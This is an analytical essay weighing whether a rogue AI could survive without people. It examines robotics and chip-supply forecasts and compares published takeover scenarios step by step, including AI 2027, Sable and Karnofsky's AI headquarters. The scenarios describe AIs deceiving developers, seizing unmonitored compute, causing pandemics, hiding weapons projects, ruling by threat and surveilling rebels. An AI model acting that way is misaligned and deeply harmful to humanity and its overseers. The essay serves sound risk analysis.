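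In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, a listener to the podcast Bankless asked how an AI could do anything in the physical world without people acting for it. Yudkowsky answered that it would start by getting people to do things, then use their help to build its own physical infrastructure, after which it would not need them. He said it would want to do this because people are so slow, and that it would not have to tell anyone. When the hosts asked whether this depended on progress in robotics, he said it depended only on the AI being clever enough to invent the technology.

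He has nanotechnology in mind, meaning tiny machines that build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. If an AI could invent such machines quickly, AI Impacts' objection would mostly fail, because the AI would not need today's chip factories. Living cells show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but not that anyone, however intelligent, could design new ones without years of experiments. The bioweapons programmes found that even existing organisms were hard to handle.

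With more ordinary machines, becoming independent is a large and visible project. *One does not simply replace the humans*, an essay replying to Yudkowsky, points out that the AI would have to take over everything from mining to final assembly. By the time it finished, other AI systems would exist, and some of them might defend people. A commenter replied that an AI could cooperate with people throughout and check at each step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* also treats automating the economy as the hard part of killing humanity. In its scenario, AI systems kill people only after people have automated the economy for them.

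If these writers are right, an AI's need for people to maintain it would delay an attack but not prevent it. People would be safe from this particular danger for as long as the AI needed them, so it matters how long that would be.

### What self-sufficiency would take

In January 2026, Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as AI systems that can go on copying themselves indefinitely without people. She counts physical equipment as part of the AI population, including the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that do construction and repairs.

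An AI can therefore be clever enough to become self-sufficient but still depend on people. Suppose an AI could learn to run power stations with robots, but people are still doing that work when they all die. The AI might not be able to build enough robots and get them to the power stations before the electricity fails. Cotra expects AIs to become self-sufficient soon after they are clever enough. She thinks AI companies and their suppliers will automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years.

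To stay switched on, a self-sufficient AI would have to repair and eventually replace everything it ran on. To multiply, it could at first run more copies on its existing chips by making its software more efficient. After that, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods, it would need substitutes for whatever ran out, and protection from rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. In January, Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do all this yet.

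In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter, she distinguished three stages in the automation of an industry. At "adequacy", machines can produce something without people, even if slowly. At "parity", losing the AI would slow the industry more than losing all the people. At "supremacy", the industry would produce more if the people left. She notes that no major industry has reached even adequacy. Tractors and combine harvesters have made farmers much more productive, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve.

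To survive without people, an AI needs to be only roughly adequate at running the industries that produce and power AI. It could make chips far more slowly than people do, as long as it made them faster than its old ones failed.

Cotra does not think a takeover has to wait until an AI can keep itself running without people. The AI might coerce or deceive people into building what it lacks, or keep firm control of the world while people still do essential physical work. An AI that was not self-sufficient could still rule, but it could not kill everyone and survive.

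### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee gave very different forecasts when they debated the subject in Asterisk in June 2026.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | More likely than not | Not plausible |
| Within 20 years | No separate figure | Less than 10% |
| Even odds | Less than 10 years away | About 50 years away |
| Never | No figure | 10–20% |

They disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies, which she thinks was also true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI would make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, whereas a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

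Lee also draws on his reporting about sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed about to spread everywhere when he wrote about them. Six years later, the company that made them was much bigger, but the robots still had not spread everywhere. As far as he could tell, the hardware needed no breakthrough, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profit margins held them back. Even after someone builds a robot with all the physical abilities of a person, he expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to make 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

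Repairs matter even more to an AI without people to help it. Suppose a robot works for seven days between breakdowns. If repairing it and making the spare parts takes two days of another robot's labour, that leaves five days for other work. If it takes eight days, the robots cannot keep up with their own repairs, and the number of working robots will fall however many the AI starts with.

### If the chip workers vanished

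Lee's best argument is a thought experiment in which everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings one machine needs to avoid a certain fault. He expects similar cases throughout the economy.

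Cotra gave two answers. The first is that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. The second is that future AI may be very good at learning unfamiliar work. It could read the textbooks, do a job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

Training before the disaster would work only for jobs that someone had already automated. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that companies further up the supply chain might have less reason to automate than a leading chipmaker. Chipmaking resembles the production line with 100 dials, so one missing supplier of a necessary chemical could stop all of it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps. Learning after the disaster avoids this problem but requires working machines to practise on, and those would be wearing out in the meantime.

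Lee was not sure replacing the workers would pay. He guessed that machines already did most of the routine work in chip factories and that people stayed mainly to fix them. Cotra replied that AI companies want far more chips than the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC can supply, so anything that helps build and staff new factories is valuable. Lee agreed about the demand, but thought the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge might be the main limit on new factories.

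### People with earpieces

An AI could also stop needing people's knowledge while it still needed their physical labour. Cotra imagined unskilled workers wearing cameras and earpieces, with an AI telling them what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will direct human labour in this way before fully autonomous robot factories exist, because directing people requires progress only in the AI's thinking.

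She thought that thousands of such workers might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile, another person has to climb a telephone pole, and a third has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable. A robot may be able to do 99% of a job, but a person still has to be there to do the remaining 1%. He still expected that AI could run a society through such workers, if they were willing, a decade or more before robots could replace them.

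Cotra guessed that keeping today's AI running also takes tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to find out the real number and track it, because it affects how an AI could take over. If the number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to keep itself running with people it had coerced or who had chosen to help it.

Even ten million people are only about one in 800 of the world's population, so an AI that needed that many could kill almost everyone else, but it would have to make sure that the right people survived. A disease that killed at random would not spare the technicians at the Chilean mine. The AI would need local knowledge to solve the same problems a ruler faces, because it would have to know who the technicians were, keep them fed, and make them obey.

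### Robots and chip factories in late 2026

Both debaters said they would watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well the robots work. Counts of shipments differ widely. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) puts the worldwide total for the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026), the head of a Chinese industry body says that China alone shipped more than 40,000. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a humanoid. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times, 2026) supports the lower count. It reports that AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots and had 43.1% of the market, which implies a total of about 22,500.

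Suppose companies make 45,000 humanoids this year, output doubles every year, and none of the robots wear out. The companies will have made more than 10 million after eight years and more than 100 million after twelve. If they made 80,000 this year instead, they would reach each total only about a year sooner. So the disputed count matters much less than whether output keeps doubling and whether the robots can do useful work.

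Most humanoid robots are not doing much work so far. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports an estimate by Alex Zhou, the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for entertainment, and that the number actually working is in the low thousands. Agility Robotics, an American company with a long record in the field, sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of $174,362. Zhou's estimate is one executive's guess, but it fits Lee's view that making robots is easier than making them useful. AgiBot told Global Times that building a prototype and organising production and long-term maintenance were entirely separate challenges.

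Chipmakers have begun to automate the work that Lee thought would still need people. Samsung has formed a team to put robots in its chip factories. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* that the first target is likely to be preventive maintenance, which still depends heavily on engineers. This seems to support Lee's account of what the people are there for, as well as Cotra's view that the companies want to replace them. Uko (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging* that Samsung is cooperating with its rivals SK hynix and Micron on a common standard for charging robots, and that all three are working towards factories without people.

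Robots already make inspection rounds at some plants. The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026) reports that the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries will use more of the four-legged Spot robots. According to Choi (2026), two Spots have patrolled the equipment floor below the production area in Singapore since April. They have walked about 900 kilometres, made more than 90,000 inspections and succeeded in 99% of their missions. At the company's Vermont plant, Spot reads gauges and checks pumps and motors for overheating. Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, Atlas, will start tests at GlobalFoundries in early 2027, partly to find out which jobs it could do.

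A robot that can notice an overheating pump is still far from being able to replace it. If everyone had died in December 2026, there would probably have been too few capable robots to keep any chip factory or large power grid running, so AI Impacts' argument holds for now. But its point about visible practice looks weaker than it did, because the practice has started and chipmakers are announcing it to the press, yet few people treat it as a warning.

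### How small the economy could be

One reader of AI Impacts' essay complained that it overstates the AI's difficulties because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them. The simplest way would be to do without the food, clothes, films and medicine that a human economy makes. An AI could get by with chips, power, and enough industry to repair the machines that supply them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses American government data on what 398 industries buy from each other and how much equipment each one needs to estimate how such an economy might perform. If robots and AI did all the work, used today's production methods and reinvested everything they made, the economy could double in about a year. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, and factories ran for no more hours than they do now, doubling would still take a little over two years.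 The economy would make far more machinery and metal than today's and provide fewer services. When a commenter asked who would buy all the products, another replied that if someone built automated factories on an alien planet, the factories could multiply whether or not the native creatures wanted anything from them.

These are input-output tables of the kind Olson criticised. They ignore substitutes, which makes the estimate more cautious here, since an AI could use substitutes too. But the tables record how much steel and electricity a factory uses, not how to run it, and the calculation assumes that AI systems can already do every job. The estimate is evidence that materials and equipment would not stop an AI economy from growing, but not that an AI would know how to run one.

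The bigger difficulty may be that chipmaking depends on so many other businesses. In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng argues that even a superintelligent AI would need a healthy human economy. The most advanced chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses them costs $20–40 billion and takes three to five years to build, and nobody would pay for one in a collapsed economy. The argument about money applies only to an AI that has to buy its chips. An AI with its own mines and robots wouldn't need investors, but it would still have to replace the suppliers' knowledge.

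An AI might avoid many of them by making worse chips. Older kinds of chips don't need extreme ultraviolet light. An AI could also draw circuits directly with a beam of electrons, which can produce very fine detail with simpler equipment. Chipmakers rarely do this in mass production because it is extremely slow, but an AI with no competitors could accept that. If chips last six years on average, an AI would have to replace about a sixth of them each year. If it could manage with 1% of today's stock, it would need annual production equal to one six-hundredth of today's stock.

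This would shorten the supply chain, but it would still be long. Printing the circuits is one of hundreds of steps, and the others need very pure chemicals, vacuum pumps and dust-free air. Slower chips may also use more electricity for the same work, which would mean building more power stations.

A small economy without people would still be easier to plan than the one Hayek wrote about. His planner had to learn what millions of consumers wanted, but an AI producing only for itself would already know what it wanted. No mechanics would lie to it about their machines, and no farmers would hide their grain. Conditions would still vary from place to place, but a copy of the AI in each factory could respond to them on the spot and tell the other copies what they needed to know. The AI would have less trouble with the dispersed knowledge Hayek described than with the tacit knowledge Polanyi described,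 because the skills people never wrote down would have died with them.

### Living on what people leave behind

People would leave a great many machines behind, so the AI would not have to restart production immediately. It would have to learn how before those machines stopped working.

Electricity would be the first problem. Without operators, most of the grid would probably fail within days, but solar panels usually last 25 to 30 years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* gives a figure of about 12 kilowatts for the power use of a server with eight AI chips. At typical outputs, about 150 large panels could supply that much on average, and three electric-car batteries could run the server overnight. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid fails, so a robot would have to do some wiring, but a good electrician could do the same job with parts from nearby houses.

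How much thinking the AI could do with one server is very uncertain. The study uses an estimate of the human brain's computing power which implies that a server could match about 30 people, but plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. At the unfavourable end, matching one person would take more than three servers. An AI that scavenged 1,000 servers might therefore have the equivalent of 30,000 workers or only 300.

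The chips would eventually fail. Suppose, for illustration, that they last six years on average and that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one. The share still working after t years is then e^(−t/6). The table compares this with chips that all start new and wear out evenly between the ages of five and seven years, which gives them the same average life.

| Years since the last new chip | Still working if the failure rate is constant | Still working if chips wear out in years five to seven |
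|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 100% |
| 6 | 37% | 50% |
| 10 | 19% | 0% |
| 20 | 4% | 0% |

If chips fail at a constant rate, the AI still has nearly a fifth of them after ten years and a few after twenty. With the other pattern, it has none after seven. Real chips probably fall somewhere in between. They might also last longer than AI Impacts' five to seven years, since data centres often replace working chips with newer ones that are cheaper to run.

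The AI could make its supply of chips last longer by keeping some switched off. Suppose the failure rate is constant, the AI needs only a tenth of the chips at once, and unused chips do not age. If it runs them all from the start, it has too few after about 14 years. If it runs a tenth and keeps the rest as spares, it has enough for 54 years. It gets the same total amount of computing either way, but the second plan gives it more time for work that thinking faster cannot speed up, such as making chips. A silicon wafer takes roughly three months to go through a modern chip factory. An AI that had to see finished chips before it could correct its process would get about 56 attempts in 14 years and 216 in 54, though it could test many variations in each.

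Everything else would be wearing out too. Chemicals would spoil, roofs would leak onto clean rooms, and idle factories might be ruined before the AI learned how to use them. Robots built from salvaged car parts would probably be clumsier than the robots that built them, and if each generation was clumsier than the last, the AI would lose the ability to do fine work. This decline is not inevitable. Machinists have long made flat surfaces from rougher ones by grinding three plates against each other in turn, and each generation of machine tools has helped to make more precise ones. But the AI would have to master such techniques before its good robots broke.

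The most important assumption is probably that the AI starts with enough robots to keep each other working. If it does, its supply of old panels and chips gives it years or decades to learn, and it can recover from many mistakes. If it doesn't, a few worn-out motors could permanently stop it within months, however many chips it has in storage. Whether the AI can choose when to act also matters, because an AI that expected people to shut it down next week might take a risk it would refuse if it could wait.

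### An AI that does not need to survive

None of this protects people from an AI that is indifferent to its own survival. *One does not simply replace the humans* calls this the worst case. Such an AI could ignore chips, robots and power stations, and would only need to know how to kill. It might still fail to cause extinction, because RAND's four requirements imply that it could stop running before it had found the last survivors. By then, however, it could have killed most of humanity.

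An AI might also want to survive but misjudge what it needs. A reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In his example, an AI seizes many of the world's computers, communications and power supplies without thinking through the consequences, which are catastrophic for people. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to contact the right technicians, but nobody answers. He worried that AI able to do this much harm might arrive before AI careful enough to avoid harming itself.

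## Published takeover scenarios, step by step

An AI that killed everyone before it could run its own power stations would soon stop running, so the order of its actions would matter a great deal. Published takeover scenarios put the steps in different orders and differ on who gives the AI its local knowledge.

The knowledge problem blocks a step if the AI has no realistic way to get the local or tacit knowledge it needs, or to hide its plans from the people who would stop it. It delays a step if the AI could learn what it needs, but only over months or years. It leaves a step untouched if the step requires little such knowledge, or if people routinely give the AI that knowledge.

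### Four scenarios that end in an attack

In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why they would try. He considered a great many AI systems, each no smarter than a person. He assumed that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computers that trained it could then run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to 300 million copies working for one year.

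Companies put these copies to work throughout the economy, so the copies do much of the managing at people's invitation. The copies then need a headquarters, a property with servers and factories that nobody will shut down. Human allies acquire it and supply the local knowledge, which makes this step a small seizure. Building robots and weapons there is managing again, and depends on workers and suppliers. Finally, copies elsewhere stop working for people and help the headquarters disable or destroy human forces. Karnofsky adds that governments might hesitate to attack a well-armed headquarters, as they do with many small countries. To deter them, the AI would have to know what they fear.

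The LessWrong post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* (2023) gives its AI less technology than most such stories do, because it assumes that vastly superhuman intelligence is impossible and nanotechnology does not work. The AI first seizes one country and rules it in secret through human puppets, who know the local politics. It cannot easily take every country at once, because different countries might require different methods, such as a secret adviser in North Korea and a puppet who can win elections in the United States. The AI then directs the building of a robot industry in the country it has taken. Finally, it kills most of the people elsewhere, which requires knowing little about them except where the survivors are.

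*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a much more detailed story with two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company's AI, Agent-5, gains power by being useful. It has access to the company's emails and internal messages, and it advises senior officials. Within a few months, it knows everything of consequence happening in the company and the US government. The victims themselves supply the local knowledge it uses to seize power. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think this requires superhuman persuasion, and say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. By the end of 2027, people have probably lost their last chance to keep control, although there are still few robots.

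In 2028, the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI acts as central planner. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for the high pay. Agent-5 manages them through phones and augmented-reality glasses, directing every detail of how they build the factories. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month. In 2029, the American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor to replace them both, so no rival is left to oppose it. The successor waits until mid-2030, when the robot economy no longer needs people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and uses drones to find the few survivors.

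The forecast dates have since changed, but this doesn't affect what the AI would have to know at each step. In November 2025, the authors added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting group, three of the authors pushed back their forecasts for superhuman AI programmers during 2025, and two of them brought theirs forward again in early 2026. In July 2026, the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the governments had not acted.

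Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put an extinction story in the middle of their 2025 book, which SuperSummary's study guide *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* retells chapter by chapter. A company releases an AI called Sable to corporate customers without realising it has its own plans. Sable seizes enough computers to run a copy that nobody monitors. Its customers supply much of its local knowledge by installing it on their networks. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would at first act through people and only later through machines.

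Sable next disables rival AI projects. This takes detailed knowledge of each one, and some military laboratories remain out of its reach. It then causes a pandemic. Because it still needs people to maintain its computers, it makes the sick depend on treatment that copies of Sable provide, so it can choose whom to save and this step involves ruling people as well as killing them. A tenth of the world's population dies within six months, and robots gradually take over the dead workers' jobs. Three years after its release, Sable learns how to make itself far more intelligent, invents molecular machines, and no longer needs people or their factories. The authors think it would probably kill the remaining humans on purpose, though they might also die as a side effect of its industry.

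Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they write that they made the middle of the story especially slow and easy to follow, and that the story could plausibly have jumped straight from Sable's first night to superintelligence.

### A scenario without an attack

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI plotted against them. Companies replace workers, and later managers, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. A government that gets its revenue from AI-run companies, and uses AI in place of officials and soldiers, depends much less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more and more of the culture that shapes people's opinions. These changes reinforce each other. For example, companies that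 profit from AI can use the money to influence the laws that govern it.

Almost every step in this scenario is management work that people ask AI to do. The scenario requires more local knowledge than any of the others because AI ends up doing nearly every job, but employers and customers provide that knowledge a little at a time. It fits the usual definition of a takeover only loosely, since power ends up with many separate systems, none of which set out to get it.

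In *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list a similar beginning among the alternatives to their own story. AI slowly spreads through the economy, and people find workarounds for its faults. Then, on an otherwise ordinary day, AI systems become able to cut humanity out by acting together. In Kulveit's version, people can lose control without the systems acting together.

### Two simpler cases

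The LessWrong post also mentions that an AI could take over without robots by enslaving people, or could kill everyone and itself. Both scenarios are useful for comparison.

In the first scenario, the AI seizes a weapon that governments cannot defend against, and threatens to use it unless they provide electricity and chips and leave its computers alone. It lets people organise their own work, so it only needs to know about the weapon's keepers, what the people in charge fear, and who is disobeying.

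In the second scenario, the AI makes or seizes a weapon and uses it with no plan to survive, so it doesn't have to know how anything works afterwards.

### The verdicts

| Scenario | Step that needs most local knowledge | Who supplies it | What the knowledge problem does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's headquarters | Building an army in secret | Allies, workers and suppliers, any of whom might report it | Blocks it |
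| The LessWrong post | Building robots and chips in one country | That country's engineers | Delays it, probably by years |
| *AI 2027* | Managing the special economic zones | Hired workers, and prices in the economy outside | Delays it |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Keeping industry going while people die | Employers and patients | Delays it |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Managing nearly everything | Employers and customers | Leaves it untouched |
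| Ruling by threat | Finding out who might switch the AI off | Officials, informers and cameras | Leaves it mostly untouched |
| Destroying without surviving | Finding the last survivors | Nobody | Probably blocks extinction, but leaves mass killing untouched |

The last row follows from the fact that an AI cannot search for survivors after it has stopped running. Most of the other entries are open to dispute.

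### Whether an army could stay secret

Timothy B. Lee raised his objection about the robot army in a reply to Karnofsky in the comments at Understanding AI. He wrote that he could not get over the part of Karnofsky's argument in which AI systems "develop enough military technology and equipment to overpower civilization." He thought that, in addition to the problems with permits and suspicious workers, the US government would probably notice large deliveries to a previously uninhabited island. Lee concluded that people would detect and stop anyone other than a state who tried to build a first-rate military, however clever the builder was.

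Hayek argued that a planner cannot collect what thousands of people know. Scattered knowledge creates a problem he did not discuss for the AI here, which cannot stop thousands of people from knowing things about its secret weapons project. If 5,000 people work on the project and each has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.7%. Having 300 million copies does not help much, because the copies can do the office work but others still have to do physical work such as pouring concrete.

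Workers do not always understand what they see, though. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to make a bomb. But the American government ran the project, so a suspicious worker had no higher authority to call. Lee's objection therefore applies much more strongly to an outsider than to whoever controls the government. In the LessWrong post, the AI already rules the officials who issue the permits and would take a worker's call, so it has to worry mainly about foreign governments, which have other ways of watching.

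The best reply to Lee is that the robot army may not have to be secret. In *AI 2027*, people build it willingly because governments fear each other, investors expect to make a fortune, and workers need jobs. Officials waive the permits. Everyone can see the factories, but a welder on the assembly line has no way to tell whom the robots will ultimately obey. Only the few people who examine how the AI thinks might notice, and they have handed most of that work to other AI systems.

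Lee already grants most of this in his concession about putting AI in charge of everything. Readers at Understanding AI disagreed about how to carry out his proposal to keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. One proposed that every repair robot take its orders from a person on site, who could supervise up to ten robots. Another replied that inspectors could not easily tell whether a robot was secretly online, so it would be simpler to ban robots with human dexterity altogether. A third objected that Lee's approach would give up a great deal of productivity. So the argument is now about whether governments would refuse to build an army for an AI, rather than whether an AI could know enough to build one, and governments in an arms race may not refuse.

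The knowledge problem therefore blocks Karnofsky's scenario only if the headquarters has to arm itself in secret. He also describes a version in which AI systems already operate many of the world's drones and other weapons when they turn against people. In that version, the weapons' owners have already done the difficult work of arming the AI systems.

### One country in one year

The LessWrong post guesses that building the robot industry might take about a year, and says the industry would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy. A country with 5% of world output would need more than four doublings to reach that size, even if it turned its whole economy over to robots on the first day. If each doubling took a year, as in the more optimistic estimates for an economy run by AI, the growth would take more than four years.

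Chips would probably slow the AI down more. It can order the engineers in its own country to teach it what they know, but the most advanced chips would still require ASML's machines. The AI would have to either make do with worse chips or keep buying these machines from abroad, which would give foreigners a way to stop it.

This AI is hiding, so a delay is dangerous for it. According to the post, the country is most exposed to outside attack during the construction period, and other AI systems could use the pause to take over countries of their own. The result might be a world of several AI-run states, where no single AI has won but people are not much safer.

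### A central planner with hired hands

*AI 2027* gives its AI an easier version of the job that Hayek thought no central authority could do well. Hayek's planner has to take charge of millions of existing workshops, each with quirks that only the people inside know. Agent-5 designs its own factories and builds them on new sites, so it knows from the start how each machine is supposed to work, and it can see at once through the workers' glasses what has gone wrong. The zones also trade with the ordinary economy, so Agent-5 can tell from market prices which materials are scarce, as Walmart's central managers can.

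The AI cannot know in advance how its designs will fail. The ground may be softer than the survey indicated, or a batch of bearings may wear out in a week. With so many people reporting to it, the AI would learn of such problems quickly, but only after they happened.

The scenario leaves little time for this. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 270 times the 45,000 or so humanoids that companies may make in 2026. That increase takes eight doublings, and even if ordinary growth provided two of them beforehand, the zones would have to fit six into a single year. AI 2027 compares the effort to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks, and expects it to go faster because superintelligences would be in charge. American aircraft production rose about sixteenfold between 1939 and 1944, which is four doublings in five years. Many of the scenario's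 robots may be simpler than humanoids, but factories would still have to expand several times faster than they did in the war.

So the knowledge problem probably delays this scenario too, but the delay would help people much less than in the LessWrong post. This AI isn't hiding a factory, and people trust it more with every week without trouble. If the robot economy became self-sufficient in 2040 instead of 2030, the AI could wait. The extra years would help only if people used them to discover its goals, or if they kept the ability to switch it off.

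### Choosing who survives

The story's account of how Sable spares the technicians it depends on makes more sense than it may at first seem. Sable has to know who they are, and people supply that information themselves. Patients tell their AI doctors about themselves, and the companies they work for already run on Sable. Since only a tenth of the population dies at first, even a trade with 50 practitioners would probably lose only about five, so few skills would disappear.

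Sable's difficulties come earlier, when it has to get past people guarding something. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that Sable's makers might have caught it if they had taken warning signs more seriously, and that better security at AI companies or biological laboratories might have stopped it. He also doubts that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI, or that intelligence agencies would blame human hackers for all of Sable's attacks.

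Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why did you pick this setup?* that Sable has many options at each point and that the story follows one route among many. How much this helps depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose Sable faces ten obstacles, and each attempt to get past one has a 70% chance of working. If it gets only one attempt at each, it has about a 3% chance of getting past them all. If it can try three independent ways past each obstacle, its chance rises to 76%, assuming nobody learns anything from the failed attempts.

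Lee's review of the book in Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, argues that a rogue AI would begin with far fewer resources than governments and large companies have, and that intelligence does not easily make up for that. The physicists and codebreakers who helped win the Second World War did not end up running their countries. Lee also expects people to have help from other AI systems, so the best AI would have to outwit humans advised by the second-best. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody will be able to steer those other systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side. The knowledge problem does not settle this disagreement, which depends on how well people can train AI to share their aims.

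At the end of the story, Sable develops molecular machines in about a week. Lee sees a tension in the book, which argues that some systems are so complicated that nobody can predict the details, yet expects a superintelligence to master the workings of life within days. If he is right that such work takes slow experiments, Sable would have to keep the old economy of robots and surviving humans running for much longer than the story allows. During that time, it would have most of the problems of a ruler and a manager.

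### Ruling people who can cut the power

An AI that ruled by threat could collect electricity much as Germany collected money from France, by demanding an amount and leaving the government to supply it. Its subjects would also keep making chips for it, so it would not need to learn how.

But unlike a human ruler, the AI would stop working if a technician opened a circuit breaker. It would depend on many people who knew how its power supply worked, and its threat would last only as long as it could carry it out. It would therefore need to know which of those people might be willing to risk everyone's lives to get rid of it, which is the kind of knowledge that coup plotters and secret police need.

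The AI could put a lot of effort into finding out. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would be one for every 27 people alive, while East Germany had one secret policeman or informer for about every 59 citizens. But many East German informers were friends or colleagues of the people they reported on, whereas a copy can follow only what a camera or computer records. An AI with obedient weapons, though, would not have to worry that its forces might stand aside, as East Germany's did in Leipzig.

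Rebels might each be ready to act if they knew the others would act at the same time, but an AI that watched their communications could make it very hard for them to agree on a time. So the knowledge problem gives the subjects some chance of ending such rule, but it does not prevent the rule from starting.

### Handing over the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes AI managing almost the whole economy, but the knowledge problem doesn't undermine this scenario. Hayek argued against a single planner, and the scenario doesn't have one. Thousands of companies each use AI to run their own business, and prices still connect them. The system that runs a café learns what the neighbourhood likes, as the owner did before it. This is the arrangement Hayek recommended, except that AI systems make the local decisions instead of people.

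Tacit knowledge would slow the change in some trades. Plumbers and nurses might keep their jobs for decades after accountants had lost theirs, and they could bargain with whoever still needed them, as Ruhr miners did for a while in 1923. But an employer who wants to replace them has good reason to record how they work, and if he doesn't, competitors who replace their workers first will undercut him.

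Once AI systems have taken over the work, people would find it hard to take back. They would need to know how to run the power grid, the hospitals and the tax office, but the employees who used to know would have retired or died, and any skills that nobody had written down would be lost. A government that decided to put people back in charge would be like Hayek's planner, trying to run an economy whose working knowledge it could not collect, and the AI systems that had that knowledge might not help.
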